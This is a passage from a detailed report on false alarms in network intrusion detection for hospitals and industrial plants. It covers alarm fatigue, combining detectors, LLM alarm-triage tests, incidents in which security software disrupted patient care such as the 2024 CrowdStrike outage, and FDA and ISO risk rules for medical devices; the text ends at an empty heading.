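Ahsan and Liu estimated the effect on a security team by simulating one that takes exactly 30 seconds to check each alarm, or 120 an hour. That pace is realistic for simple alarms. In the *Cry Wolf* (2020) experiment, 51 people each sorted 50 login alarms into true and false in a median of 15.6 minutes, or 19 seconds per alarm. In the simulation, 115 to 119 alarms arrive every hour, genuine ones at random and false ones at even intervals, and the team checks them in order of arrival. There are no false alarms before the attack, and during it they make up 0.8 to 16 percent of the total.

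The waiting time of genuine alarms rose from 56 to 154 seconds in a simulation of one hour, and from 9.49 to 11.41 hours in a simulation of one day. Ahsan and Liu describe the one-day figures as cumulative, so they are not the wait for a single alarm. But 9.49 hours spread over the roughly 2,800 alarms that arrive in a day is only 12 seconds each, whereas the formula gives almost ten minutes each at 117 alarms an hour. The unit may be a mistake, since minutes per alarm would fit much better than hours. The relative increase of about 20 percent doesn't depend on the unit.

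Two assumptions make the attack look milder than it could be. Ahsan and Liu hold the total number of alarms constant, so each false alarm replaces a genuine one. If the false alarms came on top of 115 genuine ones an hour, a share of 8 percent would bring the total to 125, more than the team can check. Ahsan and Liu also treat the share of messages that the detector wrongly flags as the share of alarms that are false. In their scenario each device sends one message a second, so a single hijacked device would cause about 2,900 alarms an hour, 24 times the team's capacity.

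However, software that groups repeated alarms from one device into a single entry would reduce those 2,900 alarms to one. The attacker would then need many devices to cause a delay. The experiment is good evidence that someone can provoke false alarms, but the simulation is little help in estimating the length of the delay on a real network.

Retraining the detectors on examples of the misleading messages stopped the false alarms, but the network that had best resisted the attack then missed more real intrusions. Its detection rate fell from 51 percent to zero for port scans and from 92 to 19 percent for one kind of database attack. A port scan is the sort of early sign that the small Polish heat plant had eight days before its turbine stopped.

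If a busy team mutes the alarms from a noisy device, a real attack through that device will raise no alarm either. Such exceptions also tend to remain after they are no longer needed. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that they accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules.

### Alarm fatigue on hospital wards

Researchers have measured the effect of false alarms on hospital staff more directly than on security analysts. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five San Francisco intensive care units for 31 days, more than 2.5 million in total. About 380,000 of these made a sound, an average of 187 audible alarms per bed per day. The researchers reviewed 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms by hand and judged 89 percent of them false.

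Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that 87 percent of patient alarms in intensive care and 99 percent on an ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly the more of these alarms they had been exposed to in the previous two hours. This doesn't prove that the alarms caused the delay, since a nurse whose patients set off many alarms may also be busier.

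Security teams, like other people, respond more slowly when they rarely find anything wrong. Similarly, staff at Petro Rabigh acknowledged the warning about the safety controllers' keys once a day without acting on it.

The two jobs differ in other respects. A nurse can often check an alarm in seconds by looking at the patient, while an analyst may have to search the logs of several computers. Nurses also regularly see patients deteriorate, so they know from experience that some alarms are real. An analyst at the Illinois centre had 11 successful attacks to learn from in four years, which may make it even harder to stay alert. The size of the delay on a ward therefore can't be used to predict the delay in a security team.

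If a hospital sends a detector's alarms to the ward, they would add to the 187 alarms per bed per day that nurses already hear. A nurse may not be able to tell from looking at the patient whether a detector's alarm is false.

### Requiring two detectors to agree

A common remedy is to raise an alarm only when two detectors flag the same traffic. Haider, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Temporal Attention Intelligence for Cyber-Resilient IoMT*, use this design in a system for medical devices, which they tested on two benchmarks that contain no medical traffic. The first detector learns each device's normal traffic. It catches 95.2 percent of attacks and flags 0.8 percent of harmless traffic. The second is a classifier that catches 98.7 percent and flags 4.5 percent. (In one of their main tests the classifier flagged only 0.1 percent of the harmless traffic, so it is unclear where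 the 4.5 percent comes from.)

Haider and colleagues multiply the two detectors' false alarm rates, 0.008 × 0.045, and get 0.036 percent, which is correct only if the detectors make their mistakes independently. Under the same assumption, the pair catches 0.952 × 0.987, or 94 percent, of attacks. It misses 6 percent, while the classifier alone misses 1.3 percent.

The independence assumption matters much more for the false alarms. The combined false alarm rate is 0.8 percent multiplied by the share of the first detector's false alarms that the second one repeats. The last column of the table shows the daily number of false alarms at each rate for the hypothetical hospital with 5,000,000 harmless flows a day.

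| First detector's false alarms repeated by the second | Combined false alarm rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% (independent mistakes) | 0.036% | 1,800 |
| 25% | 0.2% | 10,000 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 20,000 |
| 100% | 0.8% | 40,000 |

Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the actual false alarm rate lies somewhere between 0.036 and 0.8 percent, because both detectors see the same traffic. It is likely to be well above the minimum, because the first detector's score feeds into the second and makes it more likely to report an attack. If an unusual but harmless event, such as an emergency on a ward, raises the first score, it also pushes the second detector towards a false alarm. The overlap hardly improves detection, because however correlated the two detectors are, they can agree on at most 95.2 percent of attacks, the detection rate of the weaker one.

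Even if the mistakes were independent, the hospital would have 1,800 false alarms and about 47 real ones a day. Checking all of them at one minute each would take about 31 hours of work.

Wolsing, Kus and colleagues (2023), in *One IDS is not Enough! Exploring Ensemble Learning for Industrial Intrusion Detection*, measured the effect of requiring detectors to agree. They ran eight process detectors, including MinMax, Invariant, TABOR and PASAD, on the 36 attacks in the SWaT water treatment recording. Together, the eight could catch 33 of the attacks. They then repeated the test after cleaning up some detectors' alarms, for example by ignoring any Invariant alarm that lasted ten seconds or less and extending each MinMax alarm by a minute.

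| Detectors that must agree | Attacks caught | False alarms | Attacks caught after clean-up | False alarms after clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 33 | 160 | 32 | 40 |
| At least two | 30 | 68 | 29 | 15 |
| At least three | 26 | 60 | 25 | 7 |
| At least five | 14 | 16 | 13 | 5 |
| All eight | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| MinMax alone | 23 | 9 | 24 | 1 |

Requiring two detectors to agree removed more than half of the false alarms and caused only three more attacks to be missed, but the remaining 68 false alarms were far more than MinMax raised alone. Detections fell quickly as the rules became stricter. Each detector looks for something different, so these rules reject an attack that only one of them can detect. Two detectors may also flag the same attack at different times, so a rule that compares them second by second finds no agreement.

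The clean-up helped more than the voting. After it, MinMax caught 24 attacks with one false alarm, and another simple detector, which looks for sudden jumps in a reading, caught 26 with two. But Wolsing and colleagues chose the clean-up rules after studying the alarms from this same recording, so the gain at a new plant would probably be smaller.

Giving each detector its own weight in the vote worked best, but finding the weights required recorded attacks, which most plants don't have. A plant could instead reuse a combination learned at another plant. A small neural network trained on attacks on the WADI water distribution testbed caught 27 of SWaT's attacks with 18 false alarms. When trained on SWaT's attacks, it caught 11 of WADI's 14 with three false alarms. Combining detectors can help, but multiplying their error rates is not a sound way to calculate the benefit.

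### Putting a price on each error

Another way to shorten the queue is to set the threshold by cost. Howe and colleagues use a formula that balances the cost of a missed attack against that of a false alarm. They also weight each type of attack by its cost while training the model, then give each type its own threshold. In eight scenarios across two industrial environments, this reduced the total cost of errors by an average of 59 percent compared with detectors trained for accuracy, while accuracy fell by an average of 1.25 percent.

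Their price of $20 for a false alarm is reasonable when the analyst would otherwise be idle, but in a queue each false alarm also delays the alarms behind it. For the example analyst, who checks 12 alarms an hour, one more alarm adds about 7.5 minutes of waiting in total when six arrive an hour. When 11 arrive an hour, it adds nearly six hours, spread over all the alarms that follow. Most of those are also false, so delaying them does no harm, but the analyst gets to any genuine one later.

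The right alarm threshold therefore depends on how busy the team is, as well as on the harm caused by missed attacks and false alarms. A plant could raise the threshold for office computers when the queue is long and keep it low for the controllers of an acid tank, where a delay of a few minutes matters.

### AI models that check alarms first

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether large language models can do the first check of each alarm. The model searches the logs and either closes the alarm or passes it to a person. If it correctly closes most of the false alarms, the team has very few left to check.

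Results in small tests look good. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 judged 98 percent of the alarms in one set correctly and 97.1 percent in another. The second set had 35 alarms, only five of them attacks, and the model missed one attack. An agent tested in *SIR-Bench* (2026) recognised 461 of 475 genuine alarms (97 percent) and rejected 234 of 319 false ones (73 percent). According to the same paper, human analysts under time pressure typically recognise 85 to 90 percent of genuine alarms and reject 70 to 80 percent of false ones.

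In other tests, reducing false alarms caused far more attacks to be missed. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to about three, but it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alarms that showed it an attack. The share of attacks that reached the analysts fell from 53 percent to between 30 and 37 percent. A long queue delays the response to an attack, but if the model closes the alarm, analysts may never respond at all.

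*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) examines why models close genuine alarms. It tested five common types of AI agent, all built on the same model, on 1,247 alarms from a recorded attack on an office network. Of these alarms, 225 were attack-related, and the agents missed between 40 and 70 percent of them. When an agent's searches returned nothing, it often took that as a sign that the alarm was harmless, though it might have searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones.

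Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. The third requires stronger evidence to close an alarm than to pass it on to a person. The system missed 3.1 percent of the attack alarms and passed 18.4 percent of all alarms to people.

That result is less impressive than it looks because most of the attack alarms were easy to identify. Two rules triggered by web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alarms and no harmless ones. An analyst who escalated every web server error and closed everything else would have missed only 2.2 percent of the attack alarms. The five ordinary agents failed even on this test, which is a good reason for caution about them. But the test can't show how the improved system would handle attacks that resemble normal work, and it included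 only two alarms from an intruder gaining administrator rights.

None of these tests used alarms from a hospital or a plant, where the model would also need information about maintenance, shift changes and emergencies. A hospital that wants to try such a model can run it alongside its analysts, without letting it close any alarms, and compare its decisions with theirs. Because real attacks are so rare, this comparison would reveal little about the most serious error, which is closing an alarm raised by a real attack. The hospital would also have to stage attacks on a copy of its network and count how many of the resulting alarms the model would have closed.

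## Security software that interrupted patient care

A false alarm in an analyst's queue has no effect on a patient until somebody acts on it, but security software that deletes files or cuts connections automatically can disrupt care before anyone reviews the alarm. Security software running on a clinical computer can also disrupt care without raising any alarm. Security software disrupted care, or nearly did, in three well-documented events between 2016 and 2024. A misclassified file caused the first, a conflict over the computer's resources caused the second, and a faulty update caused the third.

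### Antivirus software that could delete eye images

Merge Healthcare makes Eye Station and Eye Care PACS, two programs that eye clinics use to manage their images. In April 2016 it began a recall because an antivirus scan could wrongly flag a newly captured image as an unwanted file and permanently delete it, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge Eye Station and Merge Eye Care PACS* (2017). The recall covered every version of both programs, at up to 1,627 sites. The FDA placed it in the middle of its three risk classes and closed it in June 2020.

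The antivirus software raised a false alarm, and the danger came from its automatic deletion of the image. If it had quarantined the image instead, the clinic could have restored it. A photographer can often retake an image, but cannot retake a pre-treatment image of an eye after treatment.

The recall record doesn't include the name of the antivirus product or the number of lost images. Clinics might not have noticed many of the losses. If each of the 1,627 sites captured 50 images a day, 250 working days a year, and the software wrongly flagged one image in 100,000, about 200 images would disappear each year, or one per site every eight years. A clinic would probably assume that somebody had forgotten to save the picture. Real errors would be less evenly spread.

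In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software caused it to mistake a normal Windows file for a virus, and computers around the world restarted over and over. About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals stopped treating emergency patients without traumas and postponed some planned surgery, according to CBS News' *Anti-Virus Program Causes PC Reboot Mayhem*. The Press Herald described a narrower disruption, in which the state's largest hospital sent such patients elsewhere and care continued using backup procedures.

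### A scan that froze a heart monitor

Merge also makes Merge Hemo, which displays and records a patient's measurements during heart catheterisation, a procedure in which doctors guide a thin tube through a blood vessel to the heart. A data module collects the measurements and sends them to an ordinary PC. On 8 February 2016, the PC lost contact with the rest of the system during a procedure and the monitor went black. The staff took about five minutes to restart the application while the patient lay sedated, then completed the procedure.

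According to the adverse event report, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Heart surgery patient left at risk after computers crash during operation*, anti-malware software that scanned the PC every hour caused the failure. The hospital had set the software to check every file, including patient data and images (Alder, 2016, *Anti-Malware Scan Stops Cardiac Catheterization Procedure*). Merge instructed customers to exclude those files from scans. According to Softpedia, Merge said the scan froze access to the live data and the application then crashed.

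A resource conflict caused the blackout. Nothing in the report suggests that the software misclassified a file, and a scanner that made no classification errors could have caused it too.

The report blamed the customer and found no product defect. According to Softpedia, Merge filed the report, so the company was judging its own product, though some news accounts treat the conclusion as the FDA's. Because the scans ran hourly, any procedure lasting an hour or more would overlap with one, so a scan alone can't have crashed the application every time. Perhaps the crash happened only when a scan reached a particular file at the moment Merge Hemo needed it. Seven weeks after the event, Merge began a recall of the same software over a communication fault between the monitor and the PC at start-up (FDA, *Class 2 Device Recall Merge Hemo software*, 2017). No public account links that fault to the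 February event.

### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon, an endpoint detection product, combines learned models with rules that the company's engineers write. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can block a malicious program before it does damage. An error there can crash the whole computer.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out new rules for detecting misuse of the channels through which Windows programs communicate. According to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template for these rules had 21 fields, but the Falcon software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. The mismatch went unnoticed from February because every earlier rule, including the test rules, accepted anything in the 21st field. One of the July rules required a particular value there, so Falcon tried to read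 a 21st value, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows. The program that checked new rules before release missed the error because it was written to expect 21 values from Falcon.

CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes. By then, many computers were crashing every time they started, and technicians had to go to each one and delete the file that contained them.

The cause was a faulty update to Falcon's detection rules. Falcon crashed before it could classify anything, so the crash was neither a false alarm nor a missed detection. The learned models weren't involved. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the rules as separate from the company's AI detection. The learned models reach customers only with a new version of Falcon, which CrowdStrike first runs on its own computers and then gives to early adopters. Customers can choose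 to stay one or two versions behind. The rules had no such staged release.

On the day of the outage, the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) described little or no impact at some hospitals and delayed or cancelled procedures at others.

Dennis, Evans and colleagues (2025) report in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* that ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina, had 8,647 crashes across about 14,500 devices. Most devices recovered after a restart, but 729 needed a technician. About a third of the servers that give staff access to patient records also crashed. The record system stayed up, partly because the update arrived at 12:09 a.m. local time, when few people were using it. It was early afternoon in Sydney. Dennis and colleagues write that care continued with minimal disruption,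 though they are describing their own organisation's response.

### How researchers counted the affected hospitals

The widest measurement is *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025). The team, at the University of California, San Diego, was already scanning hospitals' internet connections to spot ransomware attacks. It had usable data on 2,232 American hospitals, all using Epic's records software, from two weeks before the outage to two weeks after.

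Every three hours, the team scanned each hospital's internet addresses and recorded a disruption if the number that responded differed from the two-week average by at least two standard deviations. Every two and a half hours, it also contacted the interfaces through which hospitals exchange patient records with other organisations, and recorded any that did not respond.

On 19 July, 759 hospitals (34 percent) showed a disruption. The address scans alone identified 460 of them, the record interfaces alone 206, and both methods 93. Four researchers then tried to work out what each of the 1,098 affected services did, by visiting its web page, reading the page's code or looking up its name.

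| Category | Services | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-facing | 239 | 21.8% | Fetal monitoring, access to scans and patient records |
| Hospital operations | 169 | 15.4% | Staff schedules, networked printers |
| Research | 58 | 5.3% | Clinical trial databases |
| Not relevant or unknown | 631 | 57.5% | Donation pages, test systems, services nobody could identify |

The last category mixes services that had nothing to do with care and services that the researchers could not identify. The number of patient-facing services could therefore be anywhere from 239 to 870, if the other labels are right. (The four counts add up to 1,097, one short of the total.)

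Tully and colleagues also report that 321 services (58.1 percent) recovered within six hours and that 43 (7.8 percent) were down for more than 48 hours. These counts probably describe hospitals, because the percentages match a total of 553, the number of hospitals that the address scans identified, rather than 1,098, the number of services. The median outage of the record interfaces was 5.1 hours.

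CrowdStrike called the study "junk science", according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025). It objected that the researchers had not asked the hospitals whether they ran Windows, whether they had CrowdStrike installed, or whether their systems had really been down. The study infers the cause of the outages from their date, so the objection is sound for any single hospital but much weaker against the overall result. The record interfaces had 128 outages on 19 July, compared with an average of 6 a day in the two weeks before and 10.5 a day in the two weeks after, and a jump that large is hard to explain as coincidence.

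The address scans are weaker evidence because, like an anomaly detector, they produce false alarms. If a hospital's count followed a bell curve, it would fall at least two standard deviations below average in about one scan in 44. With eight independent scans a day, about one hospital in six would appear disrupted on an ordinary day. Real counts may be steadier, but Tully and colleagues compare the outage with ordinary days only for the record interfaces. Some of the 460 hospitals identified by address scans alone may have had no unusual problem.

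The study can also undercount, because external scans can't detect a crashed workstation on a ward and have difficulty with services in the cloud or behind a firewall. It did not measure harm to patients, so its figures are not directly comparable with the deaths linked to hospital ransomware.

### What the events mean for learned detectors

Nobody has reported that a learned network detector caused any of these events, so they can't be used to estimate how often one would interrupt care. They do show how security software can cause harm when it can act on clinical computers, and a learned detector with that ability could fail in the same ways. It could delete or block something harmless because it looks unusual. If it ran on the monitor's own PC, it would compete with the monitor for memory and processing time. Like a faulty update, a badly retrained model sent to every customer could start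 blocking normal traffic at many hospitals at once.

A passive detector can't delete an image, lock a file or crash a bedside PC, so it avoids most of these failures unless the owner also lets it control a firewall or switch.

### Learned products that already isolate devices

Some hospitals let learned security software block network activity on its own. In 2018, four more English hospital trusts signed up for software from the British company Darktrace that learns normal behaviour on a network and can respond to threats automatically, according to Digital Health's *NHS trusts sign up to Darktrace threat-hunting software* (2018). One of them, Milton Keynes University Hospital, lets it act at any hour without human approval. Darktrace claims in *Milton Keynes University Hospital* that the product blocks only the suspicious activity, so an infected device can carry on with its usual work.

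Blocking only unusual connections is much safer than disconnecting a device, because a pump that can't contact an unknown internet address can still receive its drug orders. But the product has to know which connections are usual. If the hospital moves its drug orders to a new server, the product may block the pump's connection to that server because it is also unfamiliar.

The clearest recorded success of security software in a hospital is at Dordogne GHT, a French group of 11 hospitals that installed Darktrace in 2021. The software noticed one device downloading files from an unfamiliar internet address and stopped a Ryuk ransomware attack, according to ITPro's *Darktrace AI’s Antigena helps stop ransomware attack at Dordogne GHT*. The only person quoted works for Darktrace, and the article has no figures on how often the software blocked harmless traffic.

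There is no well-documented public case of a learned security product wrongly isolating a medical device or an industrial controller. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because hospitals have little reason to publish such a mistake and ward staff might record it as an ordinary loss of connection.

In May 2026, Microsoft began a preview of a feature in its Defender security product that automatically isolates devices from the network. The feature is aimed at staff workstations, and isolation ends after a set time or when security staff release the device, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. Microsoft says it isolates a device only at a confidence threshold kept at 99 percent precision, so about one isolated device in 100 is healthy.

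A hospital can't assume the same precision, because its base rate may be lower. If compromised devices are a tenth as common there and the detector is otherwise equally good, the odds that an isolated device is compromised fall from 99:1 to 9.9:1. Precision then falls to 91 percent, so about one in 11 isolated devices would be healthy.

### Comparing the safeguards

Owners and vendors can limit the damage from automatic responses in four main ways. They can exclude clinical files from scans, release updates in stages, set the software to raise alarms without acting, or require clinical staff to approve each action beforehand. The table shows how each measure would have worked in the three events.

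| Safeguard | Deleted eye images | Frozen heart monitor | CrowdStrike crash | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude clinical files from scans | Prevents it | Probably prevents it | No effect | Malware can hide in the excluded files |
| Release updates in stages | Helps only if an update caused the error | No effect | Limits it to the first group | New detections arrive later |
| Raise alarms only | Prevents it | No effect | No effect | An attack continues until someone responds |
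| Require clinical approval | Prevents it if staff recognise the file | No effect | No effect | Delay, and more work for clinical staff |

Antivirus exclusions work only if the customer sets them up correctly. In the Merge Hemo case, the hospital had not followed the instructions. The instructions' stated aim, according to Healthcare Dive, was to protect the system without affecting its clinical performance. A manufacturer could reduce the risk of a mistake by having its installer check the antivirus settings.

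Since the outage, CrowdStrike has released each rule to a small group first, and then to larger groups if nothing goes wrong. If the July rules had first gone to 1 percent of ECU Health's devices and the same share had crashed, the hospitals would have had about 87 crashes instead of 8,647. CrowdStrike also expects staged releases to reveal sudden increases in false alarms. A rare error would probably still get through. For example, if the first group contained no eye clinics, CrowdStrike would not learn from it that the software deletes eye images.

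Alarm-only mode would not have prevented the CrowdStrike crash, because Falcon has to read its rules even when it isn't allowed to block anything. Some products don't offer the mode. In 2025, Siemens warned customers that Microsoft's Defender antivirus lacked it. On computers running Siemens' process control systems, operators could either have Defender ignore a suspicious file without raising an alarm or lose access to the file. Siemens' own manuals had specified a setting that produced no alarm. Kovacs reports in *Siemens Notifies Customers of Microsoft Defender Antivirus Issue* that with the other settings, a false alarm about an important file could stop a computer from working, and operators could lose the ability to monitor and control the plant. Siemens advised each plant to assess the risk, sort its devices into groups and choose different settings for each group.

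The security vendor Censinet similarly advises hospitals to use automatic responses more on administrative systems and less on devices that keep patients alive. The device's purpose matters because isolating it can do harm even when the alarm is correct. In the interview *Slow security in a hospital doesn't stop attackers, it stops doctors* (Zorz, 2026), Evangelos Markatos of the University of Crete gives the example of a bedside monitor that looks compromised to a security analyst but may give a nurse the first warning that a patient is getting worse. Disconnecting the monitor could stop that warning from reaching the nurses' station, so hospitals still need to ask the ward even if detectors become more precise.

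The fastest ransomware intruders move too quickly for security staff to call the ward before blocking a device. A hospital could avoid most of this delay by agreeing on the response for each type of device in advance. For an infusion pump, for example, the agreed response might be to block all traffic except to and from the server that sends its drug orders, and to call the nurse in charge before doing more. Approval has to come from someone who can see whether the device is in use, and that person may be the only nurse on a night shift. Alarm fatigue can affect these approvals too.

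Hospitals also need a way to keep working when security software fails despite these safeguards. Executives at Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts, told Healthcare Brew two years after the CrowdStrike outage that one of its main lessons was to prepare for downtime, including keeping records on paper. ECU Health had an unplanned advantage because it had given clinical staff mobile phones in the months before the outage. Many of the phones kept working, so nurses could still give medicines when the nearest workstation had crashed.

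## What medical device rules ask of intrusion detection

Merge had to recall its eye-imaging software because of mistakes an antivirus program might make. American and European rules likewise put most security duties on medical device manufacturers. Under these rules, a device should record signs of an attack and keep treating the patient during the attack. No rule limits how many attacks a detector may miss, how many false alarms it may raise, or how long it may take to raise an alarm.

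### US law and the FDA's guidance

Congress added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect in March 2023. The section, titled *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code, covers any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that an attacker could exploit. The FDA considers a Bluetooth radio or a USB port enough to meet the second condition, because somebody could use it to connect the device even if the manufacturer didn't intend that, so the section covers nearly every modern infusion pump.

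A company that applies to sell such a device must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the sale, and a list of the device's software components. It must also supply patches and maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security. The section doesn't mention intrusion detection. Its only time limits, on plans and patches, are loose. Manufacturers must patch ordinary flaws on a "reasonably justified regular cycle" and critical ones "as soon as possible". The FDA may add requirements by regulation.

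The FDA gives the detail in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February 2026 to replace a version from June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), the agency used a procedure reserved for minor changes and clarifications to align the text with its new quality system rule. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may satisfy the law in another way. But FDA reviewers use it to judge applications, so ignoring it is risky.

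The FDA recommends that manufacturers design devices so that compromises and attempted compromises can be "detected, recognized, logged, timed, and acted upon during normal use". The word "timed" does not set a deadline. Devices should record events such as configuration changes, login attempts and unusual traffic, including messages to unknown recipients. They should store these logs outside the device, and manufacturers should explain how intrusion detection software can read them. The FDA also suggests that manufacturers give customers a list of the network ports a device uses and the destinations it may contact. A hospital could check the traffic a learned detector classifies as normal against that list.

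The FDA recommends antivirus software for devices that run Windows and says manufacturers should approve several products so that hospitals can choose. It considers antivirus software generally unnecessary on the small embedded systems that many pumps use, unless a particular threat requires it.

The FDA recommends that a device keep working during an attack and withstand network outages, floods of messages, delays and scans. The manufacturer should state to what extent each part can function without its connections. Before letting a device respond to a security event in a way that affects its normal function, the manufacturer should weigh the benefit against the risk. The device should also notify the user of abnormal behaviour.

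The FDA says manufacturers should analyse separately any attack that could harm several patients at once. Its example is a ward where all the bedside monitors restart together and there are too few nurses to watch every patient. A bad update to a detector that runs on every pump could have the same effect.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers assume an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages. It also recommends testing each security control under maximum traffic, sending the device malformed messages, scanning for known flaws and having staff or outside testers try to break in. The report on those break-in attempts should state how independent the testers were, how long they worked, what methods they used and what they found. A detector like the rule-based one that began discarding genuine messages during a flood in the substation test would probably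 fail the maximum-traffic test.

The manufacturer chooses the pass marks for these tests. The FDA asks for three measurements: the share of known flaws that the manufacturer has patched, the time it took to patch them, and the time the patches took to reach devices in use. All three describe the company's maintenance, so a detector could miss every attack without affecting them.

### How security risk joins patient safety risk

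Medical device manufacturers around the world manage safety risks with the standard ISO 14971. It defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The manufacturer identifies each hazard, works out the sequence of events that could lead from it to an injury, estimates both quantities and compares the result with limits that the manufacturer has set itself. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer changes the design or adds a protective measure, checks that the measure works, and judges the remaining risk. The probability often has two parts:

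probability of harm = *P*₁ × *P*₂

*P*₁ is the chance that the dangerous situation arises, such as a pump delivering too much of a drug. *P*₂ is the chance that this situation injures the patient.

A manufacturer can estimate *P*₁ for a worn motor from past failures. The FDA considers this impossible for cyberattacks, since neither past incidents nor models can predict how often they will happen. It recommends rating exploitability instead, meaning how easily somebody could use a flaw. If a penetration tester can exploit a flaw, the manufacturer should expect real attackers to find it easier to exploit as the device ages.

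Under AAMI SW96, an American standard, medical device manufacturers run a security risk process alongside the safety one, built on the same ISO 14971 framework. They include any security flaw that could hurt a patient in the safety analysis. They also check whether each security measure creates safety hazards and whether each safety measure creates security holes. An intrusion detector that blocks commands therefore needs at least two entries in the safety analysis, one for the attacks it misses and one for the treatment it interrupts.

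IEC 81001-5-1 covers how a company develops and maintains secure health software, including threat analysis, testing and updates. The FDA accepts it as one possible framework and as partly meeting its testing recommendations. Like the other two standards, it does not specify how accurate a detector must be.

### A worked risk entry for an infusion pump

Suppose a pump delivers norepinephrine, a drug that raises dangerously low blood pressure, at a rate the hospital's order system sends over the network. A learned detector inside the pump checks each command and rejects any that looks like an attack. The manufacturer reports that on a benchmark the detector missed 1 percent of attacks and flagged 0.1 percent of harmless commands.

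| | Missed attack | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Too much drug | Too little drug |
| Sequence of events | An intruder sends a forged, higher rate. The detector accepts it, and nobody corrects the rate in time | The patient's blood pressure falls and a clinician orders a higher rate. The detector rejects the order, and the pump stays at the old rate |
| Severity | Critical or fatal, for example bleeding in the brain | Critical or fatal, for example organ failure |
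| Error rate claimed | 1% of attacks missed | 0.1% of genuine commands blocked |
| Evidence needed | Attacks by independent testers who know how the detector works, including types left out of its training | Genuine commands from several hospitals, with emergencies counted separately, and tests of how fast nurses notice a rejected order |
| Remaining risk | An intruder who sends a harmful rate within the pump's dose limit | A rejected order that a nurse overlooks |

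The dose limit in the last row is a fixed maximum built into the pump. The FDA recommends checks of this kind, along with cryptographic proof that a command comes from a trusted source. With both in place, the detector matters mainly when an intruder has taken over the order system, because the forged commands then carry valid proof.

### Why a benchmark score cannot fill the probability column

It is tempting to write 1 percent in the probability column for missed attacks. But the expected number of injuries depends on four quantities, and the benchmark bears on only one of them:

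injuries per year = *a* × *n* × *m* × *P*₂

Here *a* is the number of attacks on the hospital per year, *n* the number of pumps each attack targets, *m* the share of forged commands the detector misses, and *P*₂ the chance that a wrong dose injures the patient. Suppose each attack targets 25 pumps and one wrong dose in five causes an injury. The table shows the result for two guesses at the attack rate and two values of *m*. The higher *m* is the worst result Kus and colleagues got for attacks that were not in the training data.

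| Attacks on the hospital | 1% missed | 98% missed |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 years | One injury in 2,000 years | One injury in 20 years |
| One in 100,000 years | One injury in 2 million years | One injury in 20,000 years |

The smallest and largest results differ by a factor of nearly 100,000, and nobody has the data to tell which is closest. The share of attacks in the benchmark can't be used to estimate *a*, because the researchers who made the recording chose that share.

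Even the 1 percent miss rate depends on what the attacker does. If an attacker sends 100 different forged commands and the detector has a 1 percent chance of missing each one, independently of the others, at least one gets through 63 percent of the time. The roughly 99 rejected commands should also warn staff, if someone is monitoring the alarms. A command that gets past the detector on one pump will probably get past it on every pump that runs the same model.

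The false alarm entry is easier to fill in, because genuine commands are common and a manufacturer can count them. Suppose the hospital has 500 pumps that each receive 20 commands a day, and that 1 percent of these 10,000 daily commands are urgent. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the pumps reject ten genuine commands a day, including an urgent one about every ten days.

But urgent commands are more likely to look unusual. If the detector rejected 5 percent of them and 0.1 percent of the rest, the pumps would block five urgent commands a day. The overall false alarm rate would rise only from 0.10 to 0.15 percent, so a test that pooled all commands could easily miss the problem. To support a claim that the pump rejects fewer than 0.1 percent of urgent commands, the manufacturer would need to test about 3,000 of them with no rejections, which is a month's supply at this hospital. Manufacturers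 can't make a similar calculation for attacks, because passing a test does not limit what the next attacker will try.

A manufacturer that doesn't know the attack rate can still work out how high it would have to be for the detector to do more good than harm. The US health department (HHS) used this break-even method to assess its proposed security rules for hospitals because it found the frequency of attacks inherently difficult to predict.

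Suppose that a nurse usually notices when the pump's detector rejects an urgent command and sets the rate by hand, so that only one rejection in 1,000 causes an injury. At the claimed false alarm rate, the detector would then cause 0.0365 injuries a year. If it really stopped 99 percent of forged commands, it would prevent 4.95 of the five injuries in each attack. The benefit would exceed the harm if the hospital were attacked more than once in about 136 years. That rate would mean 44 such attacks a year across the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States, and nobody has publicly confirmed one. If the detector rejected 5 percent of urgent commands, the benefit would exceed the harm only if each hospital were attacked more than once every 2.7 years.

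These inputs are guesses, but the manufacturer can measure the false-alarm inputs. Unless attacks on pumps become far more common, the calculation favours a detector that only raises an alarm, combined with a dose limit. Such a detector would produce ten false alarms a day at this hospital, and orders could no longer be rejected.

### Retraining a detector inside a device

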